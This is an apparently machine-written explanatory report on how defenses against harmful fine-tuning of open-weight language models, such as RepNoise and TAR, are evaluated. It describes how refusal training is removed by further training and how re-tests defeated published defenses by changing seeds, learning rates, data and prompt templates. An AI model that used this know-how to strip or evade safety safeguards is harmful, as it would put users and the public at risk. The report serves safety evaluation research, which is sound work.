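# How far the reported gains of fine-tuning safety defenses depend on evaluation choices and hyperparameters

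## Fine-tuning attacks, the defenses against them, and how a defense is scored

A fine-tuning attack is further training of a released language model that weakens its refusal of harmful requests, whether or not the person training it intends this. Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses, most of them training methods meant to preserve the refusals, and their papers tend to report large gains. Each gain is measured with a handful of attacks, one or two datasets and usually one judge, the model or rule that decides how harmful an answer is. Another evaluator or an attacker could reasonably have chosen differently at nearly every step, and whether the gains would hold under those choices depends on how the attacks, defenses and scoring work.

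### How training adds refusals and removes them

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Developers first train the weights on very large collections of text, then fine-tune them by continuing the training on a smaller dataset of the behavior they want. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number that grows as the model assigns lower probability to the target answers), and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. The learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment, is one of the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts.

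Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small, often 16 or less. LoRA therefore trains far fewer parameters and needs less compute and memory than full fine-tuning.

Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning, so the tendency to refuse is stored in weights that further training can change. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes refusal training as the industry's main protection against misuse and says that a few steps of further fine-tuning can remove it.

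It is less obvious why so little training weakens refusal so much. Benign fine-tuning seems to leave the model's recognition of harm in place but weaken the link between that recognition and refusal. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied 138 versions of eight chat models, fine-tuned only on ordinary data such as general instructions, code and math problems. For each original model they fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that use the model's internal activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, and then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions. Refusal weakened in 84 of the 138, defined as a rise of at least 10 percentage points in compliance with harmful requests. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated the two classes almost perfectly in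 all 138, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, the models with weakened refusal kept a median of 0.38 of the original separation, against 0.87 in the models that went on refusing. The probes show only what information the activations carry, and the model may not use all of it.

### Accident and attack, open weights and paid services

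As those results suggest, fine-tuning can damage a model's safety without anyone intending it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reported early on that training on common, benign datasets makes a model less safe, though less so than training on harmful data. The effect can depend on which benign dataset a user picks. The Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model that Cao and colleagues studied explained how to rob a bank after training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, but still refused after the same training on grade-school math problems. The result also varies with the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Three runs that differed only in seed ended a median of 5 points apart in harmful compliance, and 26 points apart in the most extreme case.

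A deliberate attacker trains on harmful questions with compliant answers and can try again after a failure, so Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety (whether a typical user will strip the safeguards by accident) from worst-case security (whether any adversary can strip them). They compare defenses to burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A defense needs the same kind of qualification, which security researchers call a threat model. It specifies what the attacker can access and change, and what resources they have.

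The threat model depends heavily on who runs the training. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta has done with Llama, anyone can change them with any software, and the developer cannot take the release back. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service, as OpenAI and Mistral do, keeps the weights and runs the training itself on data the customer uploads. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes that arrangement mainly in terms of p, the share of harmful examples in the upload. The customer may have included them on purpose or failed to notice them. The provider can filter uploads, though imperfectly. One moderation model tested in the survey let through 7.71% of the harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of the harmless ones.

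### Where a defense can act

Huang and colleagues sort defenses by when they act. A developer can change the safety training itself before releasing the model. Vaccine, the earliest such method for language models in their survey, disturbs the model's internal activations during safety training so that the model learns to give the safe answer anyway.

During fine-tuning, a provider can hold the new weights close to the old ones, mix safety examples into the customer's data, change the system prompt or filter the data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also works at this stage, stabilizing the parts of the internal activations that mediate refusal while the rest adapt to the new task. A provider can also repair the model after fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) copies the original model's refusal direction, a pattern in the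 activations associated with refusing, directly into the fine-tuned model's weights.

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can make an attacker apply a safeguard during or after training. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for resistance to tampering, points out that only defenses applied before release are still relevant in this setting. Those are the defenses at issue here. For example, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents a method that tries to slow harmful training by flattening the loss around the released weights. It assumes that the attacker chooses the hyperparameters within a training budget.

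### What counts as a successful defense

The most explicit definition of success comes from Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. They set four conditions.

*Resistance.* M\*(t) is the defended model after t steps of harmful training, f measures harmfulness, and φ is the most harmfulness the defender will accept. Strong resistance means that f(M\*(t)) ≤ φ for every t. Weak resistance means that f(M\*(t)) exceeds φ only after more steps than the attacker can run.

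*Stability* requires that, before any attack, the defended model do about as well on harmless tasks as the same model without the defense. Without this requirement, a defense could count as successful even if it ruined the model.

The defender will not have the attacker's data, so the defense must *generalize* to harmful examples that were not used to build it. These may come from the same domain, such as other toxic text, or from a different one, which is much harder to defend against.

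*Trainability* requires that harmless fine-tuning still work, in about the same number of steps as on the undefended model. This condition is optional because a model that nobody can retrain is still protected, but without it honest users would have a reason to undo the defense.

Whether a defense counts as successful depends heavily on the harmfulness threshold φ. Rosati and colleagues offer two options: the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack, or, more leniently, that of the undefended model after a successful attack. They consider meeting the lenient threshold a research goal for difficult datasets, not an actual defense. Yet readers of a results table tend to remember the defense gain, which is the harmfulness of the attacked undefended model minus that of the attacked defended one, and any positive gain meets the lenient threshold.

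### How RepNoise works

Later the same year Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, proposed a defense designed to meet the four conditions. They started from evidence that ordinary safety training suppresses harmful capabilities, or routes around them, without removing them. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove the information itself from the model's representations, the activations that each layer passes on. It minimizes a loss with three parts:

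$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}$$

- ℓ_stability is the ordinary language-modeling loss on harmless samples. Keeping it low preserves the model's abilities.
- ℓ_ascent is the same loss on harmful questions with harmful answers. The minus sign reverses the usual aim, so training makes those answers less probable.
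- ℓ_noise is the distance between the distribution p(Z | X) and N(0, I). Here X is a harmful text, Z is the model's internal activations for it, and N(0, I) is Gaussian noise with mean zero and the identity matrix I as its covariance. If Z looked like the same noise for every X, it would carry no information about X.
- α and β are fixed numbers that weight the noise term and the ascent term.

In theory the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, but in practice the researchers used maximum mean discrepancy, which they could estimate from samples. Each training step draws a batch of harmless samples and a batch of harmful ones. The program masks the tokens that a harmful text and its safe counterpart share, so that it doesn't scramble the question along with the answer. It computes the noise distance and the harmful loss at every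 layer and averages each over the layers. It then takes the logarithm of the harmful loss, so that this loss doesn't dominate the other terms, and updates the weights.

The noise term was important in their experiments. Without it, the defended model scored 0.64 or more on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 under every attack but the mildest, while no score in the same comparison exceeded 0.13 with it. The method also seems to depend on changing the earliest layers, because the protection disappeared when the researchers barred it from doing so. They derived the loss from a model of how likely training is to move from the released weights to harmful ones, but the derivation drops several terms, and it motivates the method without guaranteeing anything.

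The paper swaps α and β between its equation and its pseudocode, where β weights the noise. The settings reported for the main result, α = 1 and β = 0.001, therefore describe two quite different defenses depending on whether a reader follows the equation or the pseudocode.

### How TAR works

Unlike RepNoise, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) takes into account what an attack does to the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which runs simulated attacks during training and adjusts the starting weights to make those attacks less effective. One version was designed to protect refusals, and others to keep the model from having knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

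Training has two phases. The developer first installs an ordinary safeguard, which need not survive fine-tuning. For refusals, existing refusal training will do; for dangerous knowledge, the researchers push the activations for such texts toward random vectors, much as RepNoise does. The second phase then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

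θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. 𝒜_train is the set of simulated attacks, and 𝔼 is the average over attacks drawn from it. ℒ_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the *attacked* model still behaves safely on the safety data 𝒟_TR. ℒ_retain is meant to preserve ordinary ability. It is the sum of the language-modeling loss on harmless data 𝒟_retain and the squared distance between the model's current activations on those data and its activations before the second phase. The two λ's set the balance between ℒ_TR and ℒ_retain.

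In each round, the program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, measuring ℒ_TR on a held-out batch at points along the way. Computing exactly how to change the *original* weights to improve those measurements would take too much computation, because it would mean working back through all 64 steps. The program instead treats the attack as if it had simply added a fixed vector to the weights, and applies the gradient found at the attacked weights to the original ones. It adds the gradient of the retain loss and takes one step. It runs 750 rounds for weapons knowledge and 100 for refusals.

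The choice of ℒ_TR was crucial. When the researchers used the attacker's own loss with the sign flipped, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the attack then recovered. For weapons knowledge, they instead rewarded the attacked model for high entropy, which means spreading its next-token predictions as evenly as possible. For refusals, they used a preference loss (direct preference optimization), which is low when the attacked model still assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to the harmful answer.

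### From defended checkpoint to published number

The main RepNoise result is a good example because Rosati and colleagues document it unusually well. They applied the defense to Llama-2-7B-chat, choosing hyperparameters from a grid of five values of α, six of β, seven learning rates and three training lengths. They then attacked the defended and undefended models in the same way, using harmful questions and answers from the public BeaverTails dataset. Both attacked models answered unseen questions from that dataset, a classifier rated the answers, and the mean rating was the harmfulness score. The table compares these choices with those behind TAR's result on biological knowledge, as Tamirisa and colleagues and Qi and colleagues describe them.

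| Choice | RepNoise, harmful questions | TAR, biological knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 42 for every run | Three repeats with different seeds |
| Trainer | Own PyTorch code | Own code |
| Learning rate | 3, 6 and 8 × 10⁻⁵ | Varied across attacks |
| Schedule | 10% warm-up, then cosine decay | Varied, e.g. constant, with or without warm-up |
| Steps | One pass over the data in batches of 8: 125 or 1,250 steps | 500 by default |
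| Attack data | 1,000 or 10,000 BeaverTails pairs | Several text collections, some held out from the defense |
| Prompt template | Question-and-answer layout | Standard multiple-choice layout, no chat formatting |
| Decoding | Greedy (always the most probable token) | None; the most probable of the letters A to D |
| Judge | Small classifier trained on BeaverTails | None; accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test |
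| Capability test | Standard benchmarks such as MMLU, before the attack | MMLU without the related subjects, before the attack |
| Averaging | Mean over answers; each setting reported separately | Mean over 26 attacks and their repeats |

Here, an attack setting means one full specification of an attack, including everything in the upper rows, from seed to attack data, and whether the attack uses LoRA or trains all the weights. RepNoise's main table has six such settings. After the attacks, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the defended model between 0.08 and 0.13. The average defense gain over the six settings is 0.58. But an attacker would keep whichever run worked best, so the worst-case gain compares the two models when each faces the setting most damaging to it. That gain is 0.74 − 0.13 = 0.61, so the choice between average and worst-case gain hardly matters for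 these six settings.

Rosati and colleagues chose the three learning rates "arbitrarily", in their own word, from a range in which attacks work at all. In an appendix they report that a rate almost four times the highest of the three, with 10,000 samples, brought the defended model to a score of 0.74, level with the undefended model's worst score in the main table. The results also depend on the seed. At the highest of the three rates, the defense withstood three passes over the data with seed 17 but failed after one with seed 7. Rosati and colleagues say that they left averages over seeds out of the main paper because of this sensitivity, and that they had not picked seed 42 for its results. Qi and colleagues later used small changes of this type to defeat both defenses in re-tests.

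The defense also had favorable data, because for the main table it trained on the same samples as the attack, which the paper calls the best case for a defender. Holding out BeaverTails categories from the defense's training made little difference, so the generalization condition holds within the domain. It failed when the attack used HEx-PHI, a different collection of harmful questions, after which the defended model scored 0.74.

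A low harmfulness score can also mean that the attacked model has stopped producing sensible text. In a wider sweep of learning rates, the defended model scored 0.00 at two rates where the undefended model scored 0.72 and 0.77, and Rosati and colleagues marked both zeros as disfluent output. Tamirisa and colleagues note that where TAR kept dangerous knowledge low after an attack, general accuracy was also low. They consider this the attacker's problem, which is defensible because a broken model is of little use to an attacker. But a broken model's score is weak evidence about refusal, and an attacker who sees that the model is broken will try a gentler setting. Some evaluators therefore set a capability limit, which is the most general ability a model can lose for the attack to still count as successful, but neither main result used one.

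The verdict also depends on the threshold φ. The original Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.05 before any attack, so all six RepNoise scores narrowly fail the stricter standard in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, but they clearly pass the lenient standard.

TAR's headline result depends more on the task. After the attacks, average accuracy on the biology questions was 35.2% with TAR and 70.5% for the undefended model, where guessing gives 25%. TAR also lowered general MMLU accuracy from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack. The gain on refusals was much smaller. Tamirisa and colleagues found that after five fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with the ordinary refusal-trained model. Some attacks were added to the test set because they had broken earlier versions of TAR. When the researchers included one of these in the training simulations,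 average accuracy over all 26 biology attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. That is a sensible way to build a defense, but it makes the average a weaker guide to attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

### Different papers, different tests

Comparing defenses requires some agreement on these choices. Hossain and colleagues checked four defense papers to see which of six common tests each one used. The papers cover TAR, Vaccine, RR (representation rerouting, which diverts the activations for harmful text) and LAT (latent adversarial training, which trains against disturbances inside the model). The first three tests measure safety, and the last three measure general usefulness.

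| Defense | BeaverTails | StrongREJECT | GPT-4 judge | MMLU | OpenLLM | SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Vaccine | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| RR | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| LAT | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |

No two of the papers use the same safety test, and MMLU is the only test of any kind that appears in two of them. Readers cannot rank these defenses from their published results, because the results are not on the same scale.

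Of the seven pre-release defenses that Huang and colleagues list, three begin with a model that already has safety training and four with one that has none, so "undefended" also means different things in different papers. A defense can get very different results when another group tests it with its own attacks. In the refusal tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, harmful prompts succeeded 74.5% of the time against an attacked RepNoise model, slightly more often than against the attacked model with ordinary refusal training. This comparison is loose, though, because the RepNoise model was a Llama 2 and the other a Llama 3.

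## Which choices belong to the attacker and which to the evaluator

An attacker who fine-tunes a released model to remove its refusals chooses the learning rate, training data, number of steps and random seed, and can change any of them after a failed run. A security claim therefore has to hold for the most damaging settings an attacker could pick, because a determined attacker will keep searching until they find them. The researcher chooses the judge, and the attacker gains nothing if it is lenient, so there is no "most damaging" judge to test against. For this choice, the researcher should show that the result holds under every option a competent colleague might have picked, which a multiverse analysis tests systematically.

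The attacker has the advantage of moving second. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) describe a defender who commits to one defense before release and an attacker who then sees the weights and chooses the data, training objective, optimizer, schedule and number of updates. The defender can't overcome this advantage by training the defense for longer, because the attacker can always respond with a larger training budget.

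The evaluator's choices can matter just as much. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran one standard prompt attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct several times, varying only details such as the chat layout, the numerical precision and the rule for which characters the attack may use. They consider each version a genuine best effort a researcher might have made. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message. The attack involved no fine-tuning, but evaluating fine-tuning defenses involves many of the same choices.

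For a model with public weights, the choices divide roughly as follows.

| Choice | Who makes it | What a security claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, schedule, steps | Attacker | The most damaging values within stated limits |
| Training data, LoRA or full fine-tuning, software | Attacker | The most damaging combination within stated limits |
| Training seed | Attacker, by repeating runs | The worst of several runs |
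| Prompt template, decoding | Both | The most damaging of the ordinary options |
| Judge, harmfulness threshold | Evaluator | Results under each defensible option |
| Test questions | Evaluator | Enough questions, and an error range |
| Capability test and limit | Evaluator | Results at more than one limit |

The provider of a fine-tuning service can fix or restrict the learning rate and the number of steps, which leaves the data as the customer's main means of attack. The threat model has to specify who controls each of these choices before anyone runs a test. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say a threat model should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

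### Choices that are hard to assign

The prompt template is the layout that surrounds a question when the model receives it. An evaluator has to pick one to run a test, but anyone who has the weights can use any layout. Qi and colleagues found that the template affected the scores of the first public version of TAR, the defense that simulates attacks during training. Before any fine-tuning attack, the model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on WMDP's biology questions in the benchmark's standard layout, but above 45% on the same questions in Llama 3's chat format.

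That comparison changed both the prompt format and the method of reading answers. In the chat format the model mostly replied in free text, so the probabilities of the letters A to D at the first position no longer reliably indicated its answer. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o and human labelers identify the answers instead. Any attacker can use the chat format, so a worst-case evaluation should include it. Only the evaluator has to choose how to read the answers, because an attacker can read the text that a scoring script misjudges. The jump disappeared in a second version of TAR, whose training data its developers had corrected. Nobody can try every template, and Qi and colleagues suggest only that evaluators test some reasonable variations.

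Random variation in scores also has to be divided between attacker and evaluator. Different training seeds produce different models, and an attacker can train five and keep the most harmful. But scores also vary because a test has a limited number of questions, and an attacker gains nothing from a lucky draw of questions. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. An evaluator who scores forty runs on a test of that size and reports the highest score will therefore overstate the worst case somewhat. Scoring the highest-scoring run again on new questions corrects this.

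In accidental fine-tuning, nobody is searching for the settings that do the most harm. A company that adapts a model to its customer-service records will probably use the software's default settings and stop once the model performs the task well enough. A defense that preserves refusals under those conditions is useful even if an adversary could defeat it quickly. Qi and colleagues agree. They take the distinction between average-case safety and worst-case security from *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), and they count protection against benign fine-tuning as progress as long as a paper proposing a defense claims no more than that.

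For accidents, the relevant number is an average over the settings people actually use, weighted by how often they use them. The average over a paper's own list of attacks is a poor substitute. Of the 28 attacks that Qi and colleagues count in TAR's test set, 20 trained on the same biology dataset and only 2 used LoRA, although LoRA broke the defense. LoRA is popular and needs little compute, so a weight of one in fourteen is too low for ordinary users as well as for attackers.

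Hossain and colleagues treat accidents in the opposite way. Their benchmark includes fine-tuning on harmless data to represent accidental damage, but they still search for the hyperparameters that leave the model most harmful. The result indicates how bad an accident could get. Most users don't need to know that, but it is relevant to a developer whose model thousands of people will fine-tune, since rare failures will then happen to somebody. Random testing is bad at finding such failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion uses, and a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. When thousands of people fine-tune a model, the share of ordinary runs that end above a harmfulness threshold would be more informative about accidents than the average or the maximum.

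### Defense gain and worst-case gain

Let M be the undefended model and M\* the defended one, and let M(s) and M\*(s) be the same models after an attack with setting s. With f as the harmfulness score, the defense gain at that setting is

$$G(s) = f(M(s)) - f(M^*(s))$$

For the worst-case gain, the evaluator first states the set S of settings that the attacker could use, and then excludes those that ruin the model. If g measures general ability and κ is the capability limit, expressed as a fraction of the ability before the attack, the settings that still count for M are

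$$S_\kappa(M) = \{\, s \in S : g(M(s)) \ge (1-\kappa)\, g(M) \,\}$$

and likewise for M\*. The worst-case gain is then

$$G_{\text{worst}}(S,\kappa) = \max_{s \in S_\kappa(M)} f(M(s)) \;-\; \max_{s \in S_\kappa(M^*)} f(M^*(s))$$

An invented example with three attack settings, none of which breaks the capability limit, shows how far the two measures can diverge.

| Attack setting | Undefended | Defended | Gain |
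|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Worst case | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

Researchers who tested only the first setting could truthfully report that the defense removed four-fifths of the harmfulness, but an attacker who tried all three would get a model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

The worst-case gain compares each model at its own worst setting, because an attacker would choose separately for each model. It can therefore differ from the smallest gain in the table. Suppose the defended model had scored 0.83 at setting 2 and 0.45 at setting 3. The gains would be 0.45, −0.03 and 0.40, and the average would still be 0.27. The two models would then have different worst settings, and the worst-case gain would be 0.02.

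The capability limit can reverse the conclusion about a defense. If setting 3 in the original table cost the defended model a quarter of its general ability but left the undefended model's intact, a limit of 10% would exclude that setting for the defended model only. The defended model's worst score would then be 0.45, and the worst-case gain would rise from 0.02 to 0.40.

Hossain and colleagues use that limit, allowing a relative drop of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They found that without any limit, their search could select models that scored as harmful but had lost much of the ability that would make them dangerous. Some defenses can't be judged fairly without the limit. Zloczower and colleagues describe "self-destruction" methods, which let harmful training go ahead but try to make the model's general ability collapse with it. If the evaluation ignored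 ability, such a method would score as a failure even when it worked as intended.

But the evaluator has to choose how large a drop in MMLU-Pro scores to allow, and the choice affects the result. Harmfulness rose further when Hossain and colleagues relaxed the limit to 20%. A single test also can't fully show whether a model has kept the skills an attacker would want. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. In the remaining cases, the limit could exclude a model that had kept most of its coding skill, for example.

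The accuracy limit also depends on which model it is measured from. For example, TAR's general MMLU accuracy had already dropped from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack. A 10% limit measured from the defended model lets the attacker reduce accuracy to about 49%. Measured from the original model, the limit is about 61%, which the defended model already fails on release. The formula above measures each model from its own starting point, so it counts only the accuracy lost to the attack, and a paper also has to report the accuracy lost to the defense.

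Finally, the result depends on S. Adding settings to S can raise the two maxima but never lower them, so the highest score in any search is a lower bound on what a better attacker could reach. The gain can rise or fall, and the comparison is fair only if the evaluator searches equally hard on both models.

### Where the worst-case norm comes from

The demand for worst-case testing predates defenses for language models. It comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defenses accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The claims for two of them held up. The other seven worked by spoiling the gradient, which attack programs use to work out how to change the input, so standard attacks failed even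 though adversarial examples still existed. The researchers circumvented six of these seven completely and one partially, within the threat model that each paper had set.

This sample covered the conference's defenses that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access, except those with mathematical proofs, so it is hard to dismiss as a selection of easy targets. Athalye and colleagues concluded that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. This applies equally to fine-tuning. They asked for adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs after the defense is final, using full knowledge of how it works.

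*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* turned such lessons into guidelines the following year, without re-testing a set of defenses. It defines robustness by the loss under the worst permitted change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

Here f is the classifier, x an input with correct label y, x′ the altered input, 𝒟 the distance between them, ε the largest distance allowed and L the loss. An evaluator can estimate an average from a few hundred random samples, but can only approach a maximum by searching. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn against running known attacks with their default hyperparameters, which other researchers tuned against earlier defenses. They also advise checking that doubling the number of attack iterations does not raise the attack's success, since almost any realistic attacker who can run 100 iterations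 can also run 1,000.

Their formula takes the maximum for each image and then averages, because the attacker can alter each image differently. The worst-case gain averages over the questions first and then takes the maximum, because a fine-tuning attacker typically trains one model and asks it every question. An attacker who kept several fine-tuned copies and chose the most harmful answer to each question would do at least as well, so the worst-case score defined above is lenient by the older field's standard.

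The guidelines also apply to critics. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated threat model may be a useful finding but does not refute the defense's claim. The threat model therefore has to be explicit. For example, RepNoise's failure at a high learning rate refutes a claim that it resists fine-tuning in general, but not a claim limited to the three learning rates in its developers' main table. Qi and colleagues note that the original paper restricted the learning rates it tested but did not explicitly include that restriction in the threat model.

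Adaptive testing soon became customary, but it was not enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defense papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen defenses from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and circumvented every one. The developers of twelve of the thirteen confirmed the results. A common fault in the original evaluations was reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

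Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal "no-free-lunch" rule that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops exactly that attack. Passing a fixed list of attacks is therefore only a sanity check. They doubt that automation can solve this problem. The best automatic tool of the time covered four of the thirteen defenses they studied, and against two of these it succeeded only partly, while their hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. An automatic search over hyperparameters has the same limitation, since it finds the worst setting in S but misses anything outside S that a person might think of.

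In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve language-model defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the model processes). They bypassed all twelve, with success rates above 90% for most, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Because automatic judges can be fooled, they checked the successful attacks by hand. Manual checks also matter for fine-tuning, because a search that keeps whichever run the judge rates most harmful will also favor runs that exploit the judge's mistakes.

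Of the 34 defenses covered by these three re-tests, two performed as well as their developers had claimed. That proportion can't be used to predict how fine-tuning defenses would do, because the attackers changed inputs and never weights, and two of the three teams picked defenses to illustrate a range of ideas. But the argument for worst-case testing depends on who moves last and what they can change, and on both counts an attacker who holds the weights is in a stronger position than one who can only alter an image or a prompt.

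### Raising the attacker's costs

A defense can be worth having even if it does not stop every attacker. Qi and colleagues accept that some defenses might make attackers work harder on average while adding no security in the worst case. The defense in the invented example is of this kind. If a score above 0.5 counts as a successful attack, all three settings succeed against the undefended model and only one succeeds against the defended model. An attacker who tries the settings in random order needs one run against the undefended model and an average of two against the defended model.

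The researchers who established the worst-case norm give this argument little weight. Athalye and colleagues say that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues contrast cryptography, where an attack would need more computation than current technology can deliver, with a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours. They assume a well-equipped attacker because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break.

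How hard it is to break is still a legitimate question, provided the claim names the cost. A safe with a 15-minute rating does that, and the rating is useful to a buyer whose guards arrive in ten. Nobody interrupts an attacker who has downloaded a model, however, so delay alone achieves little, and the cost has to be one that some attackers cannot or will not pay, such as money, hardware or skill. Weak resistance, as *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines it, is a claim of this form, with training steps as the cost. In the notation above, and with φ as the harmfulness threshold, the cost to report is that of the cheapest successful attack,

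$$C_\varphi(M^*) = \min\{\, \text{cost}(s) : s \in S_\kappa(M^*),\; f(M^*(s)) > \varphi \,\}$$

in training steps, GPU-hours or dollars, next to the same figure for the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues plot what they call cost curves, which track harmfulness and general ability as the number of updates grows, so that readers can apply their own threshold and budget.

The formula leaves out the failed runs that come before a successful one. An average over many attacks has some value here, and Hossain and colleagues report one beside the worst score, partly to indicate how much searching an attacker might have to do. But once somebody publishes the settings that worked, or the fine-tuned weights, other attackers don't have to search and need very little effort.

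An estimate of the effort needed to break a defense also depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searched for attacks, since a better attacker may find one that takes less effort. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on these defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other teams attacked the defenses, the best result was resistance to several hundred steps.

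## Repeating published evaluations with small changes

The most direct way to check a reported defense gain is to repeat the original evaluation with one thing changed. Qi and colleagues did this for RepNoise and TAR in a study published at ICLR 2025. They first ran the developers' original attack code on the released defended models, then varied the random seed, the training code, the learning-rate schedule, the fine-tuning data and the prompt template. Their attacks only fine-tuned the model, as the original threat models allow, and for RepNoise they mostly used learning rates its developers had tested. They checked with both teams that they had implemented the methods correctly.

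This design is good at refuting particular claims. If a paper reports that an attack fails, and the same attack then succeeds on the same released model, a faulty reimplementation of the defense can't explain the difference. But the study can't show how many published results would change under similar retesting, because it covers only two defenses, which Qi and colleagues chose because both papers define a clear threat model and state what would count as failure. Defenses from vaguer papers may well be less robust, but the study tested none. It also leaves out the version of TAR that protects refusals, because Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported little benefit from it. The TAR results therefore concern accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, and only the RepNoise results concern refusal.

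### Running the same attack five times

The released RepNoise code presented training examples in a fixed order and always chose the most probable token when generating answers, so repeated runs produced identical scores. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores with this setup, then shuffled the training examples and attacked the defended and undefended models five times each with different random seeds. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones. The average gain in the original table was 0.58, but at the two higher of the three learning rates, the defended model's most harmful run was almost as harmful as the undefended model's.

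For TAR, they repeated three attacks from the original paper, again five times each. All three trained every weight for 1,000 steps on the kind of biology text that TAR is meant to suppress, differing only in batch size and in how the learning rate started. Before any attack, the defended model scored about 25% on the biology questions, no better than guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the re-test, the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for each attack, not far below the original Llama model's roughly 70%. The published figures again fell within the range of the repeated runs, so the original results were real but not representative of those runs.

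Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, had turned shuffling on, but a library from Hugging Face, whose open-source software many researchers use for training, replaced their seeds with a default one without warning. They later confirmed the problem and found that, as a result, the data orders in their test attacks were a subset of those in the simulated attacks they had used to train the defense. They had therefore tested TAR on orders it had been trained to resist.

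### What a few repeated runs can establish

Suppose that a single run of an attack succeeds with probability p, and that the runs are independent, which is reasonable if they differ only in their seeds. The chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works 30% of the time therefore succeeds at least once in five tries with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83.

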